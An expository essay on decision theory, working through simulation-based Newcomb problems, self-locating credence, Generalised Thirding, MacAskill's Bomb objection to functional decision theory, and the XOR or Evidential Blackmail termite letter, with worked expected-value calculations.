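The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem if the predictor's accuracy comes from simulations. Cooper and colleagues model their 75%-accurate predictor as tossing a fair coin. If it lands heads, he fills the opaque box with probability 1/2 without simulating anyone. If it lands tails, he simulates the agent and fills the box if and only if the simulated agent takes one box. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the box is full with probability 1/4 + p/2, as in the original description.

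The agent may be in any of three positions, and the problem of dividing credence among them has the structure of Sleeping Beauty:

| Position | Thirding | Halfing |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, real agent | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tails, real agent | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Tails, simulation | 1/3 | 1/4 |

As before, one-boxing gains $1,000,000 in the simulation and costs $1,000 in either of the real positions. A causal thirder who cares about the real agent's winnings therefore values the advantage of one-boxing at

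1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

The expected number of copies facing the choice is 1.5, since there is one on heads and two on tails. Multiplying the thirder's figure by 1.5 gives $499,000, which is the ex ante advantage of always one-boxing over always two-boxing ($750,000 − $251,000).

For a halfer, the advantage of one-boxing is 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250. She takes one box too, but only because the million is so large. If the opaque box might hold $2,500 instead, one-boxing is worth 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875 ex ante, and two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625. A causal thirder still expects to gain about $167 by one-boxing, but a causal halfer expects to lose $125, so she takes both boxes and gives up $250 in ex ante expected value. The halfer makes this mistake whenever the larger prize is between two and three times the smaller one.

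The predictor could also be 75% accurate without a coin toss if it simulated the agent every time but had a careless assistant, like Neal's, who filled the box wrongly in a quarter of cases. A thirder's credence in being the simulation would then be 1/2 instead of 1/3, and the advantage of one-boxing would be 1/2 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $249,500. There are now two copies, and 2 × $249,500 is again $499,000. Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that different simulation models of the same problem all make the same policies ratifiable, even when they give different credences.

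### Agents who only resemble you

Often nobody is simulating the agent, but a twin or a predictor may still tend to act as she does. Cooper and colleagues describe such a person with a dependence function, F, which gives the probabilities of that person's acts for each policy the agent might adopt. They then ask when the agent can reason as if the dependence came from simulations.

Their main example is a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. The police wake Theodora twice, with a drug that prevents her from remembering the first waking, and her silence counts only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if they both cooperate, 2 if neither does, 5 if she alone defects, and 0 if she alone cooperates. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, then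 at each waking Theodora will cooperate with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora roughly follows her sister Dorothea but is more indecisive, and her probability always stays between 1/6 and 5/6. The formula matches a procedure in which Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea at each waking and copies the majority's choice with probability 5/6. Two wakings produce six simulations, and there is one real Dorothea, so thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 that she is a simulation.

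If she is real, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then changes Theodora's chance of cooperating at that waking by 2/3. That helps only if Theodora also cooperates at her other waking, with probability F(p), and it is then worth 3 to the real Dorothea. Altogether, the expected advantage of cooperating is

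6/7 × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − 1/7 × 2

This is zero at p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.88. At the higher value, a simulation gains about 1/3 by cooperating, and 6/7 × 1/3 exactly balances 1/7 × 2. If p is 0, the other two simulations never disagree, so Dorothea sees only the cost of cooperating, and always defecting is ratifiable too. The ex ante value of a policy is 3F(p)² + 2(1 − p), which gives:

| Probability of cooperating | Ex ante value | Ratifiable? |
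|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 (the lowest) | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 (the highest) | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The best policy is ratifiable, as the theorem requires, along with the worst policy and the ordinary causal advice to defect.

A simulation model of this kind is available only if F is a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients in the probabilities of the agent's acts. With two acts, a polynomial that varies with p meets this condition if it stays strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p does. The function 4p(1 − p) fails because it equals 1 at p = 1/2. Suppose it came from N simulated choices. Since the function is 0 at p = 0, the result would have to be defection whenever all N choices were defections. But an agent who cooperates half the time has a (1/2)ᴺ chance of defecting in all N, so the function could not reach 1 at p = 1/2.

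If F is continuous but not a suitable polynomial, simulations can still approximate it. Theodora could take a large sample of simulated choices, find the share that cooperate, and apply F to that share. As the samples grow, the approximation approaches F at every policy, and the best policies in the approximate problems approach those in the real one. Cooper and colleagues test this on a second version of the twins' problem. A drug makes Dorothea choose at random with probability 0.2, so she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1, and Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). The chance that Theodora cooperates at both wakings is therefore 0.8p + 0.1. The ex ante value, 2 + 0.8p + 0.1, increases with p, so always intending to cooperate is best.

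With N simulations at each waking, there are 2N copies in Theodora's head and one in Dorothea's. For large N, each simulated cooperation raises the chance that both wakings cooperate by about 0.4/N, so the expected advantage of cooperating is

[2N/(2N + 1)] × 3 × 0.4/N − [1/(2N + 1)] × 2 × 0.8 = 0.8/(2N + 1)

It is positive for every large N, and multiplying it by the number of copies, 2N + 1, gives 0.8, the slope of the ex ante value. The drawback of this method is that Dorothea's credence that she is the real Dorothea approaches zero as N grows.

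### Generalised Generalised Thirding

A CDT agent needs to know only what happens when it deviates slightly from a policy it expects to follow, so a model of F near that policy is enough. Cooper and colleagues use this to do without the simulations. They use the name Generalised Thirding for ordinary thirding extended to every problem with exact copies. They call their extension to agents who are not copies Generalised Generalised Thirding, and this version applies whenever F is differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined slope at every policy.

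The rule gives each dependent person j a weight ρⱼ and a response τⱼ(a), which says how j's act would turn out if the agent "were" j and chose a. The two must jointly reproduce the effect of a small change in the agent's policy. If the agent moves from π a small distance ε towards act a, then

Fⱼ changes by ε × ρⱼ × (τⱼ(a) − Fⱼ(π))

The agent's credence that it is j at a given point is proportional to the weight ρⱼ times the expected number of times j reaches that point. With exact copies, every weight can be 1 and the rule reduces to thirding. Cooper and colleagues prove that a policy is again ratifiable exactly when no small shift away from it raises the ex ante value, so the best policy is always ratifiable.

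In the second version of the twins' problem, Cooper and colleagues give Dorothea's own position a weight of 0.8 and each of Theodora's two wakings a weight of 2. Her credence that she is Dorothea is therefore 0.8/4.8, or 1/6. If she is Dorothea, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2. If she is Theodora, the chosen responses make cooperating worth 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The expected advantage of cooperating is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so she cooperates.

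### Where the method stops

Suppose two predictors examine your policy in Newcomb's problem. Each objects if there is any chance that you won't take only the opaque box, and the organisers fill that box unless both object. Always taking only the opaque box earns $1,000,000, and any other policy earns at most $1,000. The box's contents depend discontinuously on your policy, because both predictors object as soon as your probability of one-boxing falls below 1.

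If you expect always to one-box, neither predictor will object. If you are one of the predictors, choosing two boxes would make you object, but the box would still be filled because the other predictor does not. If you are the real agent, choosing two boxes gets you an extra $1,000. So if you have any credence in being the real agent, CDT favours two boxes, and the best policy is not ratifiable. It could be ratifiable only if you gave some credence to a situation in which the other predictor has already objected, which your policy rules out.

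Cooper and colleagues prove that when dependence is discontinuous, no theory of self-locating belief that is faithful and not fanciful can make the best policy ratifiable in every problem. They call a theory faithful if it always gives some credence to being an exact copy who might exist, and treats that copy's act as following from the agent's choice. They call it fanciful if it sometimes gives credence to a situation that has no chance of arising.

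They also assume that, once everyone's policy is fixed, each act is randomised independently. Suppose instead that the predictor runs two simulations that share a coin toss, and leaves the box empty only if both take two boxes. The simulations always make the same choice, so the best policy ex ante is always to take one box. But a causal reasoner who holds the other simulation's choice fixed at one box sees no harm in taking two, because the box is left empty only if both simulations switch. The best policy is therefore again not ratifiable.

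Even the theorem about exact copies assumes that the agent's situations divide cleanly into groups whose members it cannot tell apart. The assumption fails if, for example, a driver would recognise the first intersection when he is there but be unsure at the second which one he has reached. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops this assumption and constructs a case in which the best policy at the planning stage is not the best one to act on.

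### Are these still beliefs?

The driver's credence of 3/5 has a meaning apart from the policy it supports. If he made the trip many times and noted each intersection he came to, about three in five would be first intersections. Philosophers also defend thirding for Sleeping Beauty without mentioning payoffs. If such a credence makes the best policy ratifiable, that is a discovery about the credence, and arguably a point in its favour.

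Dorothea's credence of 5/6 in being Theodora, by contrast, depends on a choice of weights, and other weights satisfy the same definition. Cooper and colleagues show that if every weight is 1, her credence in being Theodora at the best policy is 2/3, and cooperating has an expected advantage of 4/15 instead of 1/6. Multiplying each advantage by the total weight, which is 3 when every weight is 1 and 4.8 with the original weights, gives 0.8 both times. The slope of F fixes only the product of the weight and the effect of her choice, so Dorothea can raise one if she lowers the other in proportion. No further fact about the twins determines whether 2/3 or 5/6 is correct.

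As a safeguard, Cooper and colleagues require that the credences not depend on the agent's payoffs, so Dorothea cannot believe whatever would make her favourite act look good. They also suggest a reason to take such credences seriously. If whether you might be something depends only on how it behaves, perhaps you should treat a prediction that is certain to match your choice as an exact copy of yourself. This view is intelligible for a near-perfect predictor, but it requires more than functionalism, because a prediction can match your choice without reproducing your thinking. It gives Dorothea much less reason to think she might be a sister who acts differently from her.

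The view also requires the agent to disregard things she can see. Suppose twins play an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, one wearing red shoes and the other blue, and the color does not affect how they choose. A causal reasoner who is sure which twin she is will defect, although cooperating is the better policy for her ex ante. For cooperation to be ratifiable, the twin who sees that her shoes are red must give some credence to being the twin in blue. Cooper and colleagues accept this and deliberately allow the agent to give credence to being in positions where she would observe something else.

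For these reasons, it seems better to treat the general rule's numbers as weights on the effects of a choice than as beliefs about who one is. Where the predictor runs simulations, the weights can also be beliefs, and CDT recommends one-boxing for reasons that a causal decision theorist can accept. In the twins' case, treating the weights as beliefs would require Dorothea to doubt who she is, which she has every reason not to do. If she is certain that she is Dorothea and that nobody is simulating her, CDT still recommends defecting.

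## When you can see what was predicted

In the cases so far, the agent chose without seeing the predictor's forecast. But a predictor can also reveal the forecast, by making the boxes transparent or writing a note. Theorists disagree even more sharply about what the agent should do in these cases, although she seems to know everything that matters.

### Transparent boxes

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes the standard version, Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The left box holds $1,000. The right box holds $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor forecast that you would take only that box, and nothing if she forecast that you would take both.

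Once you have looked in the box, your choice can't change its contents or give you further evidence about them. CDT and EDT therefore recommend taking both boxes if you are sure you are not a simulation. Schwarz accepts this advice whether the box is full or empty, because taking both always gets you an extra $1,000.

This description of the problem is incomplete. What you do may depend on what you see, so "she forecast that you would take one box" has no definite meaning until we know what she imagined you seeing. Suppose she runs a perfect simulation of you in front of a full box, or of you in front of an empty box, or one of each. She fills the real box only if every simulation she runs takes just the right-hand box. The real you then leaves with these amounts:

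| Your policy | She simulates a full box | She simulates an empty box | She simulates both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take one box only if it is full | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take one box only if it is empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |

If the predictor simulates only an empty box, you should leave the $1,000 when you see an empty box and take both boxes when you see a full one. If she simulates both cases, you should always take one box. If she simulates only a full box, you should take one box when it is full. Your plan for an empty box then matters only if she sometimes makes mistakes, in which case you should take both boxes and get the $1,000.

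A causal decision theorist can follow all this advice if she thinks she may be the simulation and cares about what the real person wins. Suppose the predictor simulates you seeing only a full box. If you see an empty box, you must be real, so you take both. If you see a full box and expect to take just that one, you expect the simulation and the real you to see the same thing, so your credence that you are the simulation is 1/2. Taking one box rather than both gains the real you $999,000 if you are the simulation and costs you $1,000 if you are real, so its expected advantage is $499,000.

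You can't infer from the predictor's accuracy which scene she simulates. If someone takes one box only when it is full, either forecast would come true, because he takes one box if the predictor fills it and both if she leaves it empty. If someone takes one box only when it is empty, neither forecast can come true. He wins $1,001,000 in the table because his simulation saw an empty box and took one, and he then saw a full box and took both. A predictor who displays her forecasts can be reliable only if she rarely meets people like him.

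### MacAskill's bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a much harsher case. You face two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a bomb, and you will slowly burn to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs you $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to predict which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and nothing there if she predicted Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and you know that nobody will ever predict your actions again.

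MacAskill devised the case as an objection to functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed. FDT tells the agent to choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is computed, including inside a predictor. In MacAskill's notation, the quantity to maximise is

Σ P(S † A) × utility(A and S)

where P(S † A) is the probability that state S would hold if the agent's algorithm, in this decision situation, produced act A. If your algorithm produced Left, the simulation would have taken Left too, and the predictor would almost certainly have left that box empty. Let V be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for you as burning to death. Under FDT, Left then has an expected cost of 10⁻²⁴ × V, and Right costs $100. FDT recommends Left unless V is above $10²⁶, which is roughly a trillion years of the world's current economic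 output.

The bomb in front of you makes no difference to this calculation, because FDT does not hold the contents of the box fixed when it compares the two outputs. MacAskill objects that you would be taking Left "in the full knowledge that as a result you will slowly burn to death". He thinks any acceptable decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act would get you, you should choose the act that gets you the most. Taking Left violates this principle. One could reply that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world, but MacAskill answers that you have credence 1 in your evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

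One commenter on MacAskill's post thinks the stakes distort our judgment. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, although they run far larger risks for less. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the error rate. With an error rate of 1%, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average, and a policy of taking Right costs $99. This version also avoids the earlier doubts about whether anyone could believe an error rate of 10⁻²⁴. Someone who has read the note and takes Left now loses $900 more than if she took Right. That looks much less insane than burning to death, but it still violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

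### How likely you are to be real

MacAskill assumes you know the bomb will kill you if you take Left. Heighn (2025) denies this in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, arguing that the predictor ran a simulation of you that saw everything relevant that you see, so you can't know whether you are the simulation. If you are, taking Left causes the predictor to leave the real box empty, and no one burns. A commenter on MacAskill's post argues similarly that if the predictor simulates you reading the note, you should take Left because you are "almost certainly a simulation".

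Whether that is true depends on your own policy. The following calculation applies thirding and CDT to MacAskill's case, and does not come from any of these writers.

Suppose the predictor shows the simulation the bomb and the note. If the simulation takes Right, she presents the real you with the same bomb and note. If it takes Left, she leaves the real Left box empty and writes no such note, and the real you takes Left for free. Suppose also that the simulation always chooses as you would, and that she errs only by misrecording its choice, which happens once in 10²⁴ times.

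If your policy is to take Left, the simulation reads the note once, and the real you reads it only when the predictor makes a mistake. The expected number of real readings is 10⁻²⁴, so a thirder's credence in being real is about 10⁻²⁴. If your policy is to take Right, the simulation reads the note once and the real you almost always reads it too, so a thirder's credence in being real is about 1/2. (A halfer's figures are half of 10⁻²⁴ and about 1/2.)

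If the simulation cares what happens to the real you, and you expect to take Left, CDT recommends taking Left. If you are the simulation and switch to Right, the predictor will plant a bomb, and the real you, who still takes Left, will burn. Taking Left therefore saves the real you if you are the simulation and kills you if you are real. Since you are almost certainly the simulation, the expected advantage of Left over Right is close to V.

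If you expect to take Right, taking Left as the simulation saves the real you only $100. Taking it as the real you saves $100 but costs your life. The expected advantage of Left is about

½ × $100 + ½ × ($100 − V) = $100 − V/2

which is negative if V is above $200. If V is $10 million, the results are:

| | You expect to take Left | You expect to take Right |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the real you reads the note | 10⁻²⁴ | almost 1 |
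| Thirder's credence in being real | about 10⁻²⁴ | about 1/2 |
| Causal advantage of taking Left now | about $10 million | about −$5 million |
| Ex ante cost of the policy | $10⁻¹⁷ | $100 |

Both policies are therefore ratifiable. Ex ante, Left is better unless V is above about $10²⁶. Taking each box with probability almost exactly 1/2 is also ratifiable, although it is the worst policy and kills the real you about a quarter of the time.

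So the commenter's argument for Left works only for people who already expect to take Left. Someone who expects to take Right has an even chance of being real, so if she takes Left because a simulation has nothing to fear, she accepts a 50% chance of dying to save $100. She can establish that Left is the better policy only by comparing the two policies from her position before she read the note.

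Being unsure whether you are real also changes EDT's advice. MacAskill writes that EDT recommends Right, which is true if you are certain that you are real. If you may be the simulation, your choice is evidence of what the other reader does. A halfer who follows EDT then compares an expected loss of 10⁻²⁴ × V for Left with a loss of $100 for Right, and takes Left if the first is smaller, as a follower of FDT would.

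Some defenders of FDT describe your choice as settling whether you are real. A commenter on Heighn's *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) says that, depending on your policy, the scene with the bomb may be almost entirely "a figment of predictor's imagination". When a reader put a similar argument to Schwarz, he replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He is right that no choice can turn a real person into a simulation, but a choice can still be evidence about which of the two you are. In the calculation above, finding yourself committed to Left should make you almost certain that you are the simulation. Schwarz can reject this conclusion only if he has some way of knowing that he isn't a simulation.

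The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory*, suggests stipulating that the simulation is not conscious. Since you are conscious, you would then know that you are real. He adds that decision theory generally assumes self-interest, and that a self-interested simulation would not care what happened to the person outside.

If someone is certain of either stipulation, CDT gives her no reason to take Left. But if she expects to take Left, a very slight doubt about both is enough to keep Left the better choice. Let f be her probability that a simulation would be conscious, and let w be how much she would care about the real person if she were the simulation, relative to how much she cares about herself if she is real. Left remains better as long as f × w is greater than about 10⁻²⁴. If she expects to take Right and V is above $200, no values of f and w between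 0 and 1 make Left better.

### If the simulation never saw the note

MacAskill does not specify what the simulation saw, and a commenter on his post points out that the answer depends on it. Suppose the simulation saw two boxes with no bomb and no note. Then only the real you can read the note, so reading it proves that you are real. Thirders and halfers agree on this, whatever your policy.

You can then choose one act for when there is no note and another for when there is. Suppose you take Left if you see no note and Right if you see one predicting Right. The simulation takes Left, so the predictor almost always leaves Left empty. Once in 10²⁴ times she makes a mistake, and you read the note, take Right and pay $100.

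| Policy | Ex ante cost |
|---|---|
| Take Left whatever you see | 10⁻²⁴ × V |
| Take Right whatever you see | $100 |
| Take Left unless a note predicts Right | 10⁻²⁴ × $100 |

The last policy is the best ex ante, and it also requires the act that looks best after you have read the note. FDT also recommends it, because the predictor never computed what you would do on reading the note, and changing that output would therefore not have changed what she put in the box. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend Right to anyone who reads the note, so the case is no longer an objection to FDT.

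A similar point came up in the comments on Heighn's 2025 post. If you may find no note, a note predicting Left, or a note predicting Right, you have eight deterministic policies instead of two, and a verdict about someone who sees no note does not apply to someone who sees one. One policy is to do the opposite of whatever the note predicts. Every honest note left for someone with that policy would be wrong, so to keep her error rate at 10⁻²⁴ with such people, the predictor could leave them an honest note no more than about once in 10²⁴ games.

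For Bomb to be a problem for FDT, the predictor must base her decision on what you would do after reading that particular note. She can't write an honest note before she knows the result of the simulation, but she can show the simulation a draft of the note and give it to the real you only if the simulation takes Right.

Another commenter on Heighn's 2025 post asks what happens if the predictor deduces your choice by analysing your brain, without simulating anyone. You would then have no reason to think you might be a simulation, so CDT and EDT would recommend Right. FDT would still recommend Left if the analysis depends on what your decision procedure would produce when you read the note. Someone else replies that FDT never required the agent to wonder whether she was a simulation. If so, Heighn's argument that you can't know whether you are real supports Left only for predictors that simulate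 you, and FDT needs a separate defence for other predictors.

### What FDT asks you to suppose

FDT's own argument for Left depends on what would have happened if your decision procedure had produced a different output, and critics doubt that there is an answer to this. Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares treat the output as a mathematical fact, so a follower of FDT who considers a different output has to suppose that a mathematical falsehood is true. Mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction, but there anything follows from the false assumption. If the same held here, "my procedure produces Left" would imply both that the box was empty and that it contained a bomb. Schwarz also asks why FDT needs an impossible supposition, when an agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes Left, which is an ordinary possibility.

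MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and omits it wherever ours shows one. If its users take the sign to mean "positive", the two calculators do the same thing in different notation, but if they take it to mean "negative", the calculators do different things. Heighn replies that the calculators run different algorithms but both contain the same calculation, so their outputs depend on it whatever the users take the sign to mean. A commenter on MacAskill's post would match each output of one calculator with the corresponding output of the other, which is enough to predict one from the other whether or not we call them the same.

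These replies work well when the predictor simulates you faithfully, but they are harder to apply when it uses a procedure that only resembles yours. Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT gives no advice unless the simulation is exact, because nobody has explained how a change in one algorithm would affect a similar one. He thinks that using the probability that the similar algorithm matches yours would not help, because FDT would then count every statistical correlation between algorithms, including ones that its defenders want to ignore.

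This is a serious gap in the theory, but it may not matter much for Bomb. If V is $10 million, FDT favors Left as long as the chance of a bomb is below about one in 100,000, supposing that your procedure produced Left. Anyone who accepts that it makes sense to ask about this chance when the simulation is good does not need to know exactly how closely the simulation resembles your procedure. If the predictor relied on your nationality instead, your procedure would not influence the forecast, and both MacAskill and Heighn take FDT to recommend what CDT does.

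### Judging the branch or the policy

Suppose 10²⁴ people whose policy is Left and 10²⁴ people whose policy is Right face the predictor, who bases her decision on what they would do after reading the note. On average, one person whose policy is Left burns to death and the others pay nothing. Almost everyone whose policy is Right pays $100. Heighn judges the policies by these totals and concludes that Left is correct. Among real people who have read the note, almost all of those whose policy is Right survive, and the one person who takes Left dies.

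Schwarz prefers to compare how well people do once they are in a given situation, however they got there, but he admits he can't prove this is the better test. A follower of FDT can't prove the opposite just by pointing to the larger group, because the dispute is about which group to count.

Heighn repeats a comparison that a commenter named Vaniver made in reply to MacAskill. Condemning the policy of taking Left because of the one death is, on this view, like calling people foolish for boarding a plane that later crashed, when we should judge them by what they knew when they boarded. This is a fair defence of someone who adopted the policy before she knew what was in the box, but it fits the act of taking Left less well. The passengers didn't know the plane would crash when they boarded, whereas the reader of the note is like someone who learns this at the gate.

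Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, offers a more general reason to use the earlier odds. He thinks a decision problem must include some procedure that puts people into it, and that we should judge their choices by the probabilities that procedure gives. In Bomb, someone who would take Left has almost no chance of facing a bomb under that procedure. If MacAskill had simply offered a choice between a box that burns you to death and one that costs $100, FDT would recommend the $100 box.

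MacAskill replies that it can't be right to maximise expected value by your earlier beliefs. If you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus, you should choose hummus. Demski agrees, and says this is consistent with his view because, judged by your earlier beliefs, the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer. Your policy about sandwiches doesn't affect what you learn about your tastes, so using the new information can only help. But in Bomb, your policy for what to do after reading the note affects whether you will read it.

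The sandwich is therefore no counterexample to Demski's view. But in his reply he explains only why an agent would want a policy of choosing Left, not why she should follow it after the unlikely event has happened, when the only remaining effect is her death.

Bentham's Bulldog tests that last step with a case in which the policy is worth far more than $100. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor wakes you only if she predicts that, thirty years after waking, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no further benefit. She is right 99.9% of the time, so you have a 99.9% chance of waking if you would do it and a 0.1% chance if you would refuse. If being awake is worth much more to you than a leg, the policy of cutting it off is clearly better ex ante. Bentham's Bulldog still thinks it would be crazy to do it when the thirty years are up, because you are already awake and cutting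 off your leg can't make that more likely.

He reaches the same verdict as MacAskill does in Bomb, although the policy now gains you decades of life instead of $100. This suggests that the objection to FDT doesn't depend on how little the policy gains. But the case also gives defenders of FDT their most attractive example, because almost everyone who would refuse to cut off a leg never wakes up. If the predictor's simulation ran through all thirty years, you might also be inside it, and your refusal could keep the real you asleep.

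Some people who would take Left see it as keeping a commitment, not as the rational choice once the bomb is in front of them. You expect to do better overall if you are someone who does whatever she would have bound herself to do, so you resolve in advance to be that person. You then take Left because you resolved to, as you might keep a promise you would rather break, while admitting that Right would be better for you now. This fits the distinction Bentham's Bulldog draws between dispositions that are good to have and acts that are rational. FDT would then be only an account of which commitments to make.

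MacAskill reaches a similar position without FDT. He proposes global CDT, which applies CDT separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else we might evaluate. It can recommend becoming a cooperative person while also implying that a particular act of cooperation is a mistake. He thinks this preserves what is attractive in FDT, its attention to what sort of agent to be.

In Bomb, however, global CDT might never recommend the disposition to take Left. MacAskill's predictor is long dead. If she died before you were born, no resolution you make can influence what she put in the box, as with the prediction based on a DNA sample. So if you are sure that you are real, CDT favours being disposed to take Right on seeing a bomb. You would have a causal reason to commit yourself to Left only if you thought you might be the predictor's simulation.

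## Demands that reach you because of a prediction

In Bomb, the agent learned from a note what the predictor had already put in a box. A predictor can also write to ask for money, and can choose whom to ask by predicting who would pay. What the recipient can infer from getting such a demand can then depend on how she will respond to it.

### The termite letter

Soares and Fallenstein devised a case of this kind, Evidential Blackmail, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). The best-known version comes from *Functional Decision Theory*, the 2017 paper in which Yudkowsky and Soares set out FDT. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what she would do on reading a letter that asks for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if the house is infested or she would pay,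 but not both. The letter explains all of this. Yudkowsky and Soares call the case XOR Blackmail, after "exclusive or", the logical term for "one or the other, but not both".

Suppose that the chance of termites is 1% and that the predictor never errs.

| Policy | House infested (1%) | House sound (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Letter comes, lose $1,000,000 | No letter, lose nothing | $10,000 |
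| Pay | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | Letter comes, lose $1,000 | $10,990 |

The homeowner's policy determines whether they get the letter when their house is sound or when it is infested, but it has no effect on the termites. Among 10,000 homeowners who would refuse to pay, about 100 get letters, and all of their houses are infested. Among 10,000 who would pay, about 9,900 get letters, all of their houses are sound, and they pay the predictor a total of $9.9 million for nothing. Judged before any letters are sent, refusing is therefore the better policy by an average of $990 per homeowner.

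A follower of EDT who has read the letter pays anyway, because given the letter, paying means that she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing means that she has them and loses $1,000,000. Her payment is evidence that the house is sound, but it has no effect on whether there are termites. A predictor who knows that she follows EDT can therefore collect $1,000 from her whenever her house is sound.

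The predictor does not have to be perfect. If she predicts both payers and refusers correctly 99% of the time, a refuser who gets the letter has only a 50% chance of having termites, because 1% of houses are infested and 1% of her predictions are wrong. Given the letter, the expected loss is still $500,000 for refusing and about $1,100 for paying.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the tickle defence, which works for EDT in the smoking case, fails here. However well the homeowner knows her own mind, the letter and her answer together still imply whether she has termites, so she pays even if she already knows that she will. The only exception is a homeowner so sure of refusing that she gives paying a probability of zero, because she then cannot condition on paying.

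CDT and FDT both recommend refusing to pay, for different reasons. A causal decision theorist holds the state of the house fixed, so paying would only cost her $1,000. If her house is infested, she thinks that had she paid, she would have lost the $1,000 as well, which would mean that a perfect predictor had made a mistake. A follower of FDT thinks that had she paid, the letter would not have come. Both agree that paying would not have got rid of the termites.

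This makes the letter a better test of EDT than Newcomb's problem. David Lewis complained that EDT recommends "managing the news" and commends the ostrich as rational. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the complaint but think that Newcomb's problem does not establish it, since FDT and some other rivals of EDT also recommend taking one box. With the termite letter, a follower of EDT behaves almost literally like the ostrich. Before the post comes, if she expects to pay, she would give up to $990 to have someone burn the letter unread. She would give the same amount for a contract that stopped her from paying.

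The demand is much larger in Soares and Fallenstein's original case. An artificial agent that trades on the stock market assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can read its source code sends it a message on the same terms as the termite letter and asks for $100 million. Before any message arrives, the expected loss is $600,000 for an agent that would refuse and $100.2 million for one that would pay. An agent that follows EDT still pays once it has read the message, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million.

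### A reader who may be the simulation

These calculations assume that whoever reads the letter is real. Treutlein (2017) questions that assumption in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*. He argues that the decision theories become "more updateless" when the agent is unsure whether it is the predictor's simulation, because it then reasons without knowing which position in the problem it occupies.

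How much this helps a follower of EDT depends on her rule for self-locating belief. The figures below come from applying halfing and thirding to the termite letter, and are not Treutlein's. Assume that the predictor always runs one simulation of the homeowner reading the letter, whether or not the house is infested, and then sends the real letter if the terms require it. Also assume that the simulated homeowner cares about the real one's losses as if they were her own.

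There is now a reader in every possible world, so a halfer learns nothing about the termites from reading the letter. Her credence in them is 1% whether she conditions on paying or on refusing. Her expected losses are

refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

These are the ex ante figures, and she refuses.

A thirder also takes account of how many readers each world contains. If the homeowner refuses, an infested house has two readers, one simulated and one real, and a sound house has only the simulated one. The odds of termites are then 0.01 × 2 to 0.99 × 1, or 2 to 99. If she pays, it is the sound house that has two readers, and the odds are 0.01 × 1 to 0.99 × 2, or 1 to 198. Her expected losses are

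refuse: (2/101) × $1,000,000 ≈ $19,802

pay: (1/199) × $1,000,000 + (198/199) × $1,000 ≈ $6,020

So the thirder pays. Paying lowers her credence in termites from about 2% to 0.5%, and she values that reduction as if she had removed the termites herself.

The simulation limits what the predictor can extract from a thirder who follows EDT. If she were sure she was real, she would pay up to $1,000,000. Because she might be simulated, she will pay at most about $14,850, roughly one and a half times her expected loss from termites. The thirder would therefore refuse the original demand for $100 million, since one and a half times $600,000 is only $900,000. But a researcher who knew this could still get $890,000 from her.

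The halfer's refusal also requires her to be more than about 95% sure that there was a simulation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the predictor made the forecast without one. Without a simulation, a refuser reads the letter only if her house is infested, so the letter is again evidence of termites for anyone who refuses. The halfer's expected loss is then about $11,100 if she refuses and $10,000 if she pays, so she pays. In the original case she needs to be only 0.2% sure of a simulation to refuse, about the same as a causal halfer in Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes. The thresholds differ because of the size of the demand. Paying $100 million is such a bad policy that even a small chance of being the simulation rules it out, but paying $1,000 costs only $990 more ex ante than refusing, and a slight suspicion of termites outweighs that.

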